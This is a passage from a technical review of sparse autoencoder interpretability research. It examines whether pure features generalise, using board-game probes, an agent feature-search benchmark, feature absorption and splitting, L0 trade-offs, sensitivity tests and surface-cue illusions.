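The Othello result is good evidence that precision measured on a large sample holds up on new examples. An F1 of 0.95 requires a precision of at least 0.90, even with perfect recall (0.95 / 1.05). So features with a precision of 0.95 or more on the first set of games had a combined precision of at least 0.90 on the second, even though combining features adds up their false alarms. For chess, an F1 of 0.85 guarantees a precision of only 0.74, so precision could have fallen further.

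These scores are somewhat inflated because Karvonen and colleagues set the firing threshold at whatever level gave the best F1 on the test games, and the table shows the best of hundreds of SAEs. An appendix also gives 0.67 for what looks like the same chess test. They don't report the precision of individual features on the new games, which would have shown directly whether features picked for their purity stay precise.

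The combined features did much better than the best single ones because many high-precision features respond to a configuration of pieces. Whenever a feature for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" fires, there is a white knight on f3, but the feature doesn't fire in most positions with a knight there. Dozens of such features together cover most of those positions.

For some concepts, the precision requirement left too few features to do this. The combined features for detecting whether the player to move could give check had an F1 of only 0.27. The best single feature scored 0.54, but the researchers suggest that its precision may have been below 0.95, in which case selecting for purity would have excluded it.

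Success on new games doesn't prove that a feature represents the concept, either. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a chess model with random weights, the combined features still scored 0.95 at predicting whether the player to move had a queen, close to the trained model's 0.97. The random model had learned nothing about chess, but its features could still reflect the move number, which is part of the text, and queens tend to disappear as a game goes on.

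*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that results like this are common. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Testing on held-out examples from the same source protects against luck, but it doesn't rule out correlations like the one between move number and queens, which is just as strong in the new games.

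### Ten AI agents search a dictionary

Researchers often choose a feature using only a few dozen texts they wrote themselves. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well features chosen this way perform on new examples. They gave AI agents a description of a concept and access to a dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, and asked each agent to submit the one feature that best represented the concept. The agents could write up to 64 texts at a time and see either which features fired most strongly or how strongly particular features fired.

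The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts, including six languages, cats, tax filing and weather forecasts, with three of the concepts tested at two layers. Ten agents each did every task three times, for a total of 600 searches. The researchers scored each submission on a fixed set of 20 texts that the agents never saw. Eight expressed the concept, eight were hard negatives, and four were unrelated. A feature's activation on a text was its average activation on the three tokens where it was strongest.

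The selectivity score is $100 \times (2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1)$, with negative values set to zero, so 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect separation. The rank score compares the feature's prominence among all the features firing on the positive texts with that of a reference feature the researchers chose. The steering score measures how much steering with the feature makes the model's answers express the concept.

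| | Best agent | Lowest agent | Researchers' reference features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 83.36 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 98.92 |
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 46.92 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 100 by definition |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 20.54 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 57.75 |

The selectivity scores are strong for SAE features, corresponding to average AUROCs of about 0.96 for the best agent and 0.92 for the lowest-scoring one. The test texts included hard negatives, and the agents had not used them in their searches. Tan and colleagues used the same 20 texts while choosing the reference features, so the 98.92 for those features is not a held-out score. Some of the six-point gap between the reference features and Kimi K3's picks could come from this selection.

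The averages hide some bad failures. In one round of the Portuguese task, the agents' ten submissions included only six different features. Tan and colleagues list every activation on the eight Portuguese sentences and 12 controls, so we can calculate each feature's purity, counting any activation above zero as a firing. With this mix of texts, a feature firing at random would have a purity of about 40 percent.

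| Feature | Chosen by | Fires on Portuguese | Fires on controls | Purity | AUROC | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 89% | 1.00 | 89 |
| 41424 | Kimi K3 (also the reference feature) | 8 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 53% | 1.00 | 85 |
| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 53% | 0.96 | 84 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 56% | 0.70 | 0 |
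| 68458 | Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 of 8 | 8 of 12 | 47% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 114418 | Claude Opus 5 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 38% | 0.71 | 0 |

Three of the six features didn't fire on some ordinary Portuguese sentences. Feature 68458 didn't fire on one about children playing in the rain. It did fire on the English sentence "The warranty expires at the end of the year", and more strongly than on five of the eight Portuguese sentences. Feature 84579 didn't fire on three Portuguese sentences, including one about battery research.

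Luck in a large search doesn't explain all of this. Claude Opus 5 submitted feature 114418 even though it had tested the feature on a Portuguese passage and its English translation, and the feature had fired more strongly on the English one (4.50 against 3.81). A more varied set of positives would have exposed the problem with feature 68458. In GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, that feature fired at 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings and not at all on a Portuguese request for a restaurant table. An agent that had tried only the first passage would have thought the feature was excellent at detecting Portuguese.

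A careful search can find a feature that holds up on new examples, as Sol's own choice did. The feature wasn't among the top 80 on any of Sol's first eight Portuguese passages, and Sol found it only after asking for the top 500. Sol then tested it on Spanish and Galician translations, English text about Portuguese, and a list of Portuguese words. It fired on the word list but not on the Spanish or the English. On the evaluation set, its only false alarm was an English sentence containing a list of Portuguese words. However, it fires faintly. Its average rank in the dictionary was 643, against 13 for the reference feature, so its rank score was only 4 out of 100.

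### Purity can rank these features wrongly

Feature 41424 had a perfect AUROC but a purity of only 53 percent, because it fires weakly on many texts that mention Portuguese as well as strongly on Portuguese itself. It would rank below feature 84579 on purity, even though 84579 missed three of the eight Portuguese sentences. The lowest activation of 41424 on a Portuguese sentence was 14.4, and its highest on a control was 13.0. A threshold of 14 would have given it perfect purity and recall on these texts, but a threshold chosen using these texts would need to be tested on others.

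The same pattern appears across the benchmark. Kimi K3's features fired on 99 percent of the positive texts and 55 percent of the hard negatives. With a threshold of zero, their purity was therefore at most about 64 percent, and any false alarms on the unrelated texts would lower it. Yet they ranked positives above hard negatives 96 percent of the time.

In the property listings task, several agents chose between two features partly for their purity. Feature 84434 fired on some adverts unrelated to housing, and feature 17219 was purer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected 84434 for this reason, and seven of nine searches by three agents ended with 17219. Kimi K3 submitted 84434 because it covered a wider range of listings. On the evaluation texts, 84434 had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.92 for 17219. It was also slightly better at steering the model towards property listings, but it made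 52.5 percent of the answers repetitive or incoherent, compared with 32.5 percent for 17219.

This is only weak evidence against purity, because the evaluation set is small. Eight positives and 12 controls make 96 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.92 means about eight of those pairs were in the wrong order. A single control text that outscored every positive would cause that.

The set is also too small to establish that a feature is good. For GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature, one false positive in 12 is compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.2 to 38 percent. Feature 41424 had a perfect AUROC on the evaluation texts and no false positive on the English passage about Portugal that Kimi K3 wrote. But it fired at 45.58 when Claude Opus 4.8 tried it on a French passage about Brazil, more than four times as strongly as on the Portuguese passage in the same test. Its AUROC would not have been perfect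 if the evaluation set had included that French text.

### The direct test nobody seems to have run

Researchers could directly test whether purity predicts held-out performance by measuring the purity of several thousand features on a selection set and correlating it with precision, F1 or AUROC on a held-out set. No published study seems to have done this. The closest studies choose features on one set of data and then measure something other than purity on another.

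*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment on four SAEs trained on layers of two small Pythia language models. The researchers used separate data to train the SAEs, interpret the features, and test the features' effects. They defined each feature's "concept" as the next token most over-represented when the feature fired. They scored features by enrichment, which is that token's share of the feature's firings (the feature's purity) divided by the token's overall frequency (the base rate). A feature can have high enrichment but low purity. If a token makes up 1 percent of the text and 10 percent of a feature's firings, the feature's enrichment is 10 but its purity is only 10 percent.

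The researchers tested the 150 features in each of four SAEs that ranked highest on enrichment, a measure related to purity. They removed each feature's contribution from the model's activations on new text. A feature passed if this harmed predictions of the feature's token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could compare with controls that were active equally often, 45 percent passed, against 0.5 percent of the controls. The share of features that passed ranged from 24 to 58 percent across the SAEs. Some of the features that failed may have stayed just as enriched on the new text, since a feature can reliably indicate a token without the model needing it to predict that token.

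Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also measured the effects of removing features. They selected features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755, with four pairs of models and SAEs. Some selection methods, such as correlations and rank tests, used only how a feature's activations varied with the model's output. Another used the model's gradients to estimate how much changing the feature would change the output. On the new prompts, removing the features chosen by gradient had larger effects on average than removing those chosen by any of the activation-based methods.

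Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

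A bad result on new data can also come from the search rather than the dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied features that indicate whether a question is answerable and found good ones that the standard search had missed in the Gemma 2 SAEs. The Portuguese task had the same problem, since all the agents searched a dictionary that contained features 41424 and 49607, but several submitted something much worse.

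## Why do pure features miss cases of their own concept?

Pure features miss cases of their own concept mainly because training rewards an SAE for using few features at once. When one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S", the SAE can use one feature instead of two by encoding both concepts in the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature off. The general feature then misses some cases of its concept but stays as pure as before. Researchers call this absorption. Features can also miss cases because the SAE has divided a concept between several of them, or because it allows too few features to fire on each token.

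### How absorption works

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and showed why training produces it. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a unit vector $\mathbf{s}$ and the word "short" as a perpendicular unit vector $\mathbf{w}$. If we ignore everything else the model represents, the activation vector for "sand" is $\mathbf{s}$ and the one for "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$.

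A person would hope for one feature per direction. Both features would fire at strength 1 on "short", and together they would reconstruct $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ exactly. But an SAE can get the same reconstruction from a single feature by making two changes. The direction of the "short" feature changes from $\mathbf{w}$ to $\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{s}$, so this feature now supplies the S information too. The encoder row of the "starts with S" feature changes from $\mathbf{s}$ to $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}$. That feature still fires at strength 1 on "sand", but on "short" its activation is

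$$(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}) \cdot (\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature on "sand" | 1 | 1 |
| "Starts with S" feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | exact | exact |

The reconstruction loss is the same in both columns, but the sparsity loss is lower after absorption. In the many SAEs that fix the length of every direction at 1, the merged feature would have to fire at about 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the total of 2 before absorption.

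Chanin and colleagues prove the general case with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If both concepts are present in a share $p_{11}$ of examples, and only the general one in a share $p_{10}$, the average sparsity cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will always find it. To test whether training does, the researchers trained a tiny SAE on artificial activations built from four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one accurate feature for each. They then made one concept, present in 5 percent of examples, occur only alongside another that was present in 25 percent. The SAE learned the absorbed arrangement, which reduces the sparsity penalty for the pair from 0.30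 to 0.25. Absorption also appeared in a variant of the TopK SAE, where leaving one feature inactive allows another to be active.

In the four-concept example, the general feature fails to fire on 5 of every 25 examples of its concept, so its recall is 80 percent, while its purity is 100 percent. If a feature also fires on a few examples outside its concept, absorption lowers its purity, but only slightly. Suppose a feature fires on all of 100 S-words and on 2 of 100 other words, for a purity of 98.0 percent. If absorption then stops it from firing on 30 of the S-words, its purity falls to 97.2 percent (70 of 72).

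The "short" feature fires only on words that start with S, so it is also a perfectly pure detector of "starts with S". Searching for the purest S feature therefore doesn't distinguish a feature that fires on most S-words from one that fires on a single word.

Absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary a little, its feature fired at 1.00 when the concept appeared alone and at 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. When the general concept was weaker than usual, at 0.75, the feature did not fire. The 0.22 counts as a firing with a threshold of zero but as a miss with a threshold of 0.5. Raising a feature's threshold to remove weak false alarms can therefore turn partly absorbed cases into misses.

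### Feature 6510 and the word "short"

The same researchers looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using the *Gemma Scope* SAEs. They gave the model prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80 percent of the words, then found the SAE feature whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. They scored both the probe and the feature on the held-out 20 percent.

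At layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature and had an F1 of 0.81, which means its recall was at least 68 percent. In one prompt with a series of S-words, it fired on every one except "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired on that word instead.

This could have been a coincidence, since a feature for the word "short" should fire on "short" anyway. To test whether it carried the letter information, the researchers zeroed one feature at a time and measured the score the model gave to S, the correct letter, minus the average score of the other letters. Zeroing feature 1085 reduced this margin by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed the component along the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test. Zeroing the rest of the feature had no significant effect, so that component was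 responsible for the drop.

Feature 1085 has only a small component in the S direction, with a cosine similarity to the probe of 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Someone reading its strongest examples would see only the word "short" and would have no reason to suspect that the feature also carried spelling information.

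Gaps like this may also make interventions unreliable. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by switching off the correct letter's feature and switching on a different letter's. This worked well on average with the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, but the edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain the failures, since switching off a feature that is already inactive does nothing.

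### Splitting

A larger dictionary often has several specific features where a smaller one had a single general feature, which is called splitting. In a layer 0 SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Each feature could be perfectly pure for "starts with L" and still miss every token the other covers.

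Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption because the missing cases follow a pattern a person can describe. K-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only $k$ features, detected it. A feature counted as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding a second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, which had not split, no extra feature added as much as 0.01.

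It can be hard to tell whether a feature represents one type of a concept or represents the whole concept but misses some cases. The apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 does not fire on some apostrophes, and it could fit either description depending on how someone words its label.

### How common is absorption?

To count cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues took all the words whose first letter the probe classified correctly and looked for those on which every main feature for that letter was silent, including any split ones. For each of these words, they estimated the effect of removing each active feature. They counted the word as absorbed if one feature's effect was clearly larger than all the others' and that feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate for a letter is

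$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from *Gemma Scope* and some trained for the paper on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate varied widely from letter to letter, and was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active features.

This measure probably underestimates the true absorption rate, because it ignores words on which the main feature fires weakly and words where several features share the absorbed information. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. After that, the model has already copied the letter information to the end of the prompt, so removing features at the word has little effect.

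Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, revised the measure to deal with these problems. Their version doesn't remove features at all. It uses the probe's direction as a ruler and adds up how much each active feature contributes along it. If $M$ is the contribution of the main features and $A$ is that of all the others that point the same way, the score for a word is

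$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

A word scores zero if the main features already account for everything the probe detects. The final score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. In the partial example above, the general feature supplied 0.22 of a concept with strength 1.00, and the specific feature supplied the other 0.78. The revised measure would score this case 0.78, while the original measure would not count it because the main feature still fired.

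The revised measure may instead be too high. With the settings Karvonen and colleagues used, any feature with a slight positive component along the probe's direction counts toward $A$, so some of the score could come from accidental overlap between directions.

Both measures test only first letters, because spelling is easy to check. But the argument from the loss applies wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". A feature for a particular slur could in principle absorb the "toxic" direction, and a toxicity feature would then fail to activate on some of the worst texts. These studies don't show how often that happens.

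### Matryoshka SAEs

*SAEBench* compared seven kinds of SAE, and the Matryoshka type had the least absorption. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries together, and each one has to reconstruct the activation vector using only its own features. The smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but probably not for "short". If its S feature did not activate on "short", no other feature in that dictionary would supply the S information, and the reconstruction would be less accurate.

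Absorption got worse in every type of SAE as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU SAEs, the oldest type, had the most absorption. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30 to 40 percent advantage for the Matryoshka design on absorption and on a test of removing unwanted correlations, though its reconstruction is somewhat less accurate. The advantage was clearest when 40 to 200 features fired on each token. Above 200, the Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others.

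### Too few features per token

L0 is the average number of features that fire on a token, and whoever trains an SAE sets it directly or through the sparsity penalty. *SynthSAEBench* found that features have higher precision and lower recall at a low L0 on artificial activations, and the first-letter tests showed the same trade-off in a real model. Someone who compares features from several SAEs and keeps the purest will therefore tend to pick one from the sparsest SAE, where features miss the most cases.

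Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a low L0 also damages the features themselves. They built artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time, and trained SAEs with different L0 values. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed in parts of other concepts. With an L0 of 18, some features were also mixed, but many were still correct.

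Training produces mixed features when L0 is too low because they lower the reconstruction error. With only 5 features allowed to be active at once, a dictionary containing the 50 correct directions had a reconstruction error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE's mixed dictionary. An SAE that can't use enough features to represent every concept present reconstructs the input better when its features include parts of other concepts that usually occur together.

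The mixing also gives a feature negative components of concepts that rarely occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature with a negative component of "Harry Potter". If the encoder row contains it too, a French poem about Harry Potter would activate the feature less strongly, perhaps not at all. This would show up in the selection set only if the set contained such a poem. Positive components would cause false alarms instead, so a badly chosen L0 can also reduce purity.

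The evidence from real models is less direct. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested k-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. F1 was highest when L0 was around 200 and fell at lower values. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But F1 combines precision and recall, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer misses.

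Studies also disagree on the best L0. For single first-letter features, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests, although absorption alone kept improving at higher values. These differences make sense if a higher L0 trades precision for recall, because the best balance then depends on the task and on how many features a probe can use.

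### Testing a feature on texts like its own examples

Absorption scores require a concept with known labels and a good probe, which most features don't have. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test that needs neither. It measures sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires on new texts similar to texts known to activate it.

The researchers ran 2 million tokens through the model and collected 15 passages for each feature. Ten contained the feature's strongest activations, and the other five came from a sample that favoured stronger activations. Each passage included ten tokens on each side of the one that activated the feature. The researchers showed these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to write new texts that kept what the passages had in common and varied in the same ways. They then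 ran ten of the new texts through the original model. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these ten texts that activated it.

GPT-4.1-mini received no written label for the feature. In early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because labels were sometimes too general. Leaving the label out also prevents a bad description from being counted against the feature, a problem that affects the FADE scores described earlier.

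The main results come from an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of the 2,061 features tested, 1,347 had an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could tell from a written label where the feature would fire. Among those 1,347 features:

| Sensitivity | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
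| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. About 94 percent of the interpretable features fired on more than half of the new texts, which is favourable to SAEs, but the other 6 percent still amounts to thousands of features in a large dictionary. The correlation between sensitivity and auto-interpretability was only 0.24, so a good label is weak evidence of how often a feature will miss.

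A feature might also fail the test because GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad texts. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's known examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79 percent "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They also rated 83 percent of the 24 passages that did activate the feature "indistinguishable". They rated all 16 texts written for some other feature "weakly related" or "unrelated", so they were not just approving everything.

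Some misses may still come from the test. In about 30 percent of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the key word, and features failed more often on these texts. This could explain three of the eight features with a sensitivity of zero.

Before running the test, the researchers excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, and features that stopped firing on many of their examples when these were shortened. This removed 79 percent of the features sampled from the million-feature SAEs and 51 percent of those sampled from the 65,000-feature SAEs. The second rule prevents the test from penalising features that need a long context, but the results apply only to fairly common features that respond to short passages.

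Features in wider SAEs were less sensitive. Among the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, which fits the first-letter results. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of SAE from *SAEBench*, which they tested on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

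Even in Matryoshka SAEs, features became less sensitive as width increased, although absorption on first letters hardly worsened. Absorption may therefore not be the only reason that wider dictionaries have less sensitive features, or first letters may be a poor guide to absorption elsewhere.

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee high recall. Sensitivity is measured on new texts modeled on examples where the feature already fires, while recall also counts the parts of the concept where it never fires. The capital-L feature could have a sensitivity of 100 percent and still miss every lowercase word. Likewise, the 15 examples for feature 6510 would never include "short", so the new texts might not include it either.

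### Did the gap exist in the selection set?

A pure feature that misses many cases on new data may have missed as large a share of them in the selection set. The slang feature, for example, had a recall of only 24 percent on the tokens used to find it. If its recall were the same on new tokens, its performance would not have declined, and anyone could have found the weakness by calculating recall on the selection set.

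In other cases, the selection set contains none of the examples that the feature misses, so its recall is perfect there but falls on new data. For example, an agent that had tested the Portuguese feature 68458 only on the passage about Sunday mornings would not have discovered its misses by calculating recall.

The risk depends on how many positive examples there are. If a feature is silent on a share $a$ of its concept's cases, and the examples are independent, the chance that $n$ positive examples include none of the silent ones is $(1-a)^n$:

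| Positive examples | Silent on 10% of cases | Silent on 5% | Silent on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | practically none | practically none | 5% |

SAEScientist-Bench uses eight positive texts per concept. A feature that fails to activate on 5 percent of a concept's cases would still activate on all eight texts about two-thirds of the time, and so appear complete. Detecting a feature that misses 1 percent of cases takes about 300 positive texts.

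These figures are optimistic because missed cases tend to cluster. Absorption stops a feature from firing on particular words or subtopics, so 300 sentences from one source might not contain the affected word. A held-out set from the same source would probably lack it too, and the feature would pass both tests. The missed cases would show up only in text from a different source.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the slang and Portuguese features miss cases because of absorption, splitting or something else. To find out, we would need to check which features fire on the missed examples and whether those features carry the missing information, as in the test on "short".

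### Can several features together cover the missing cases?

If another feature fires on some of the cases that a pure feature misses, a detector could use both. This works well for feature splitting. For example, two features are enough to cover capital and lowercase L, and a k-sparse probe finds them easily.

Choosing features by purity can also work when a concept is spread over dozens of features, as the chess and Othello experiments showed. In those experiments, a feature that covered only one configuration of pieces was still useful as long as it was nearly always right.

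Absorption in language is harder to repair by adding features. Chanin and colleagues tried k-sparse probes with up to 15 features on the first-letter task, and in their typical examples each feature beyond the split ones raised F1 by less than 0.01. The "short" feature adds only one word and its variants, so catching all the missed cases could take a separate feature for every absorbed word.

Finding those features also takes a lot of data. As calculated earlier, a feature needs about 22 firings, all correct, to rule out luck in a search of 131,072 features on a balanced set. If "short" makes up 0.1 percent of the S-words in the selection set, a feature that fires only on "short" needs about 22,000 S-words to reach that count. Requiring a minimum number of firings guards against features that look pure by luck, but it also excludes the narrow features that would fill the gaps. The board-game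 studies avoided this problem because a thousand games contain many labelled positions, and the same configurations recur often.

Combining features can raise recall, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of examples contain the concept, and one feature has a recall of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Its purity is 86 percent. Combining it with 39 others that have the same false-positive rate might raise recall to 95 percent, but if their false alarms fall on different examples, the combined false-positive rate is 4 percent and purity drops to 19 percent.

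An easier repair may be to measure how far an activation vector points along the feature's decoder direction. In the toy model, absorption changes the encoder row of the "starts with S" feature but leaves its decoder direction at $\mathbf{s}$. The measurement therefore gives $\mathbf{s} \cdot (\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}) = 1$ for "short", the same as for "sand", which recovers the missing case. In a real model, thousands of directions overlap, so the measurement would rarely be exactly zero when the concept is absent. Researchers would have to choose a threshold on labelled examples and check it on others. With enough labelled examples, they could also train a dense probe, which would not depend on how the SAE had divided the concept. The first-letter probes classified "short" correctly even though feature 6510 did not activate.

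## Does a pure feature track the concept or a surface cue?

A feature can have perfect purity because it responds to a word, format or writing style that accompanies the concept in the selection set. If "wait" appeared in every reasoning text and nowhere else, a feature for the word "wait" would look like a perfect reasoning feature. Held-out examples from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake, because the word would separate them just as well. Testing whether a feature tracks the concept or the cue requires texts that contain the cue without the concept, or the concept without the cue. When researchers built such texts for features that seemed to detect reasoning, they found that most of the features depended at least partly on cues.

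### Why a random split doesn't reveal a cue

As an illustration, take a selection set of 1,000 worked solutions to maths problems and 1,000 web pages:

| | Contains "let's" | Doesn't contain "let's" |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 950 | 50 |
| Web pages | 5 | 995 |

A feature that fires only on "let's" has a purity of 99.5 percent (950 of 955) and a recall of 95 percent. In a random held-out half of the texts, about 475 solutions and two or three web pages will contain the word, so both scores will hardly change. More data of the same kind won't lower them either, because the link between "let's" and worked solutions is a real property of this dataset rather than luck.

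A feature for mathematical reasoning and a feature for "let's" could agree on 1,945 of these 2,000 texts. If the reasoning feature fires on all 1,000 solutions and on 20 web pages, its purity is 98.0 percent, which is lower than that of the "let's" feature, so a search for the purest feature would choose the wrong one. On new texts where "let's" is equally common in solutions and in other writing, such as recipes, the purity of the "let's" feature would fall to the base rate.

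The slang study's dataset controls for individual words, but a dataset can be built to control only for cues that someone thought of in advance.

### The BERT illusion

Researchers found a version of this problem before SAEs became popular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The examples that activated a neuron most strongly in one dataset could suggest a single simple concept, while those in another dataset suggested something else. To take an invented example, a neuron that responds to lists of names might seem to represent film casts in a set of film reviews and football teams in a set of sports reports.

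The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. The same effect appeared for linear combinations of neurons. An SAE feature's activation is a linear combination of the activation vector's entries followed by a threshold, so its form doesn't rule out the illusion. Training for sparsity might make the illusion rarer, but the BERT experiments didn't test this.

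Drawing examples from varied sources offers some protection against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neurons may avoid it for this reason. Its examples came from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and each set of strongest examples included text from at least two of them. The neurons also had the narrow role of promoting one particular next token. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text.

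### Why an SAE might favour a cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that the sparsity penalty can favour surface cues over the concepts they accompany. The ICML machine-learning conference lists the same paper as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Its theory splits a reasoning text's activation vector into two parts:

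$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", that appears with the same strength $a$ in every reasoning text. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything else about the reasoning. It differs from text to text and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, so its typical size along each one is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

Suppose an SAE has a feature for every one of these directions and its loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. The code with the lowest total loss shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions, the cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64 percent of its squared length. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so the code keeps about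 1 percent of their total squared length.

Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much of the second part survives on average, where $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ holds the activations for the other directions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_{2:k} \rVert^2 \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

This limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

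The theory assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model represented "this is reasoning" along one direction, an SAE could encode it as easily as the word "wait". The proof therefore shows how an SAE could encode a surface cue without encoding the concept, but only experiments can show whether this happens in real models. Ma and colleagues present the theory as a motivation for their experiments.

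### Choosing candidate reasoning features

Their main experiments covered three open models. They studied three layers each of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, using SAEs with 16,384 features from *Gemma Scope 2*. They also studied one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, using an SAE with 65,536 features that was trained partly on reasoning text.

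The reasoning examples came from a set of 1,000 difficult maths problems with detailed solutions and from a broader set of questions with written-out reasoning. The other examples came from the Pile. The researchers took 1,000 texts from each source and cut them to 64 tokens. They scored each feature by its highest activation on any token in a text, then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation:

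$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

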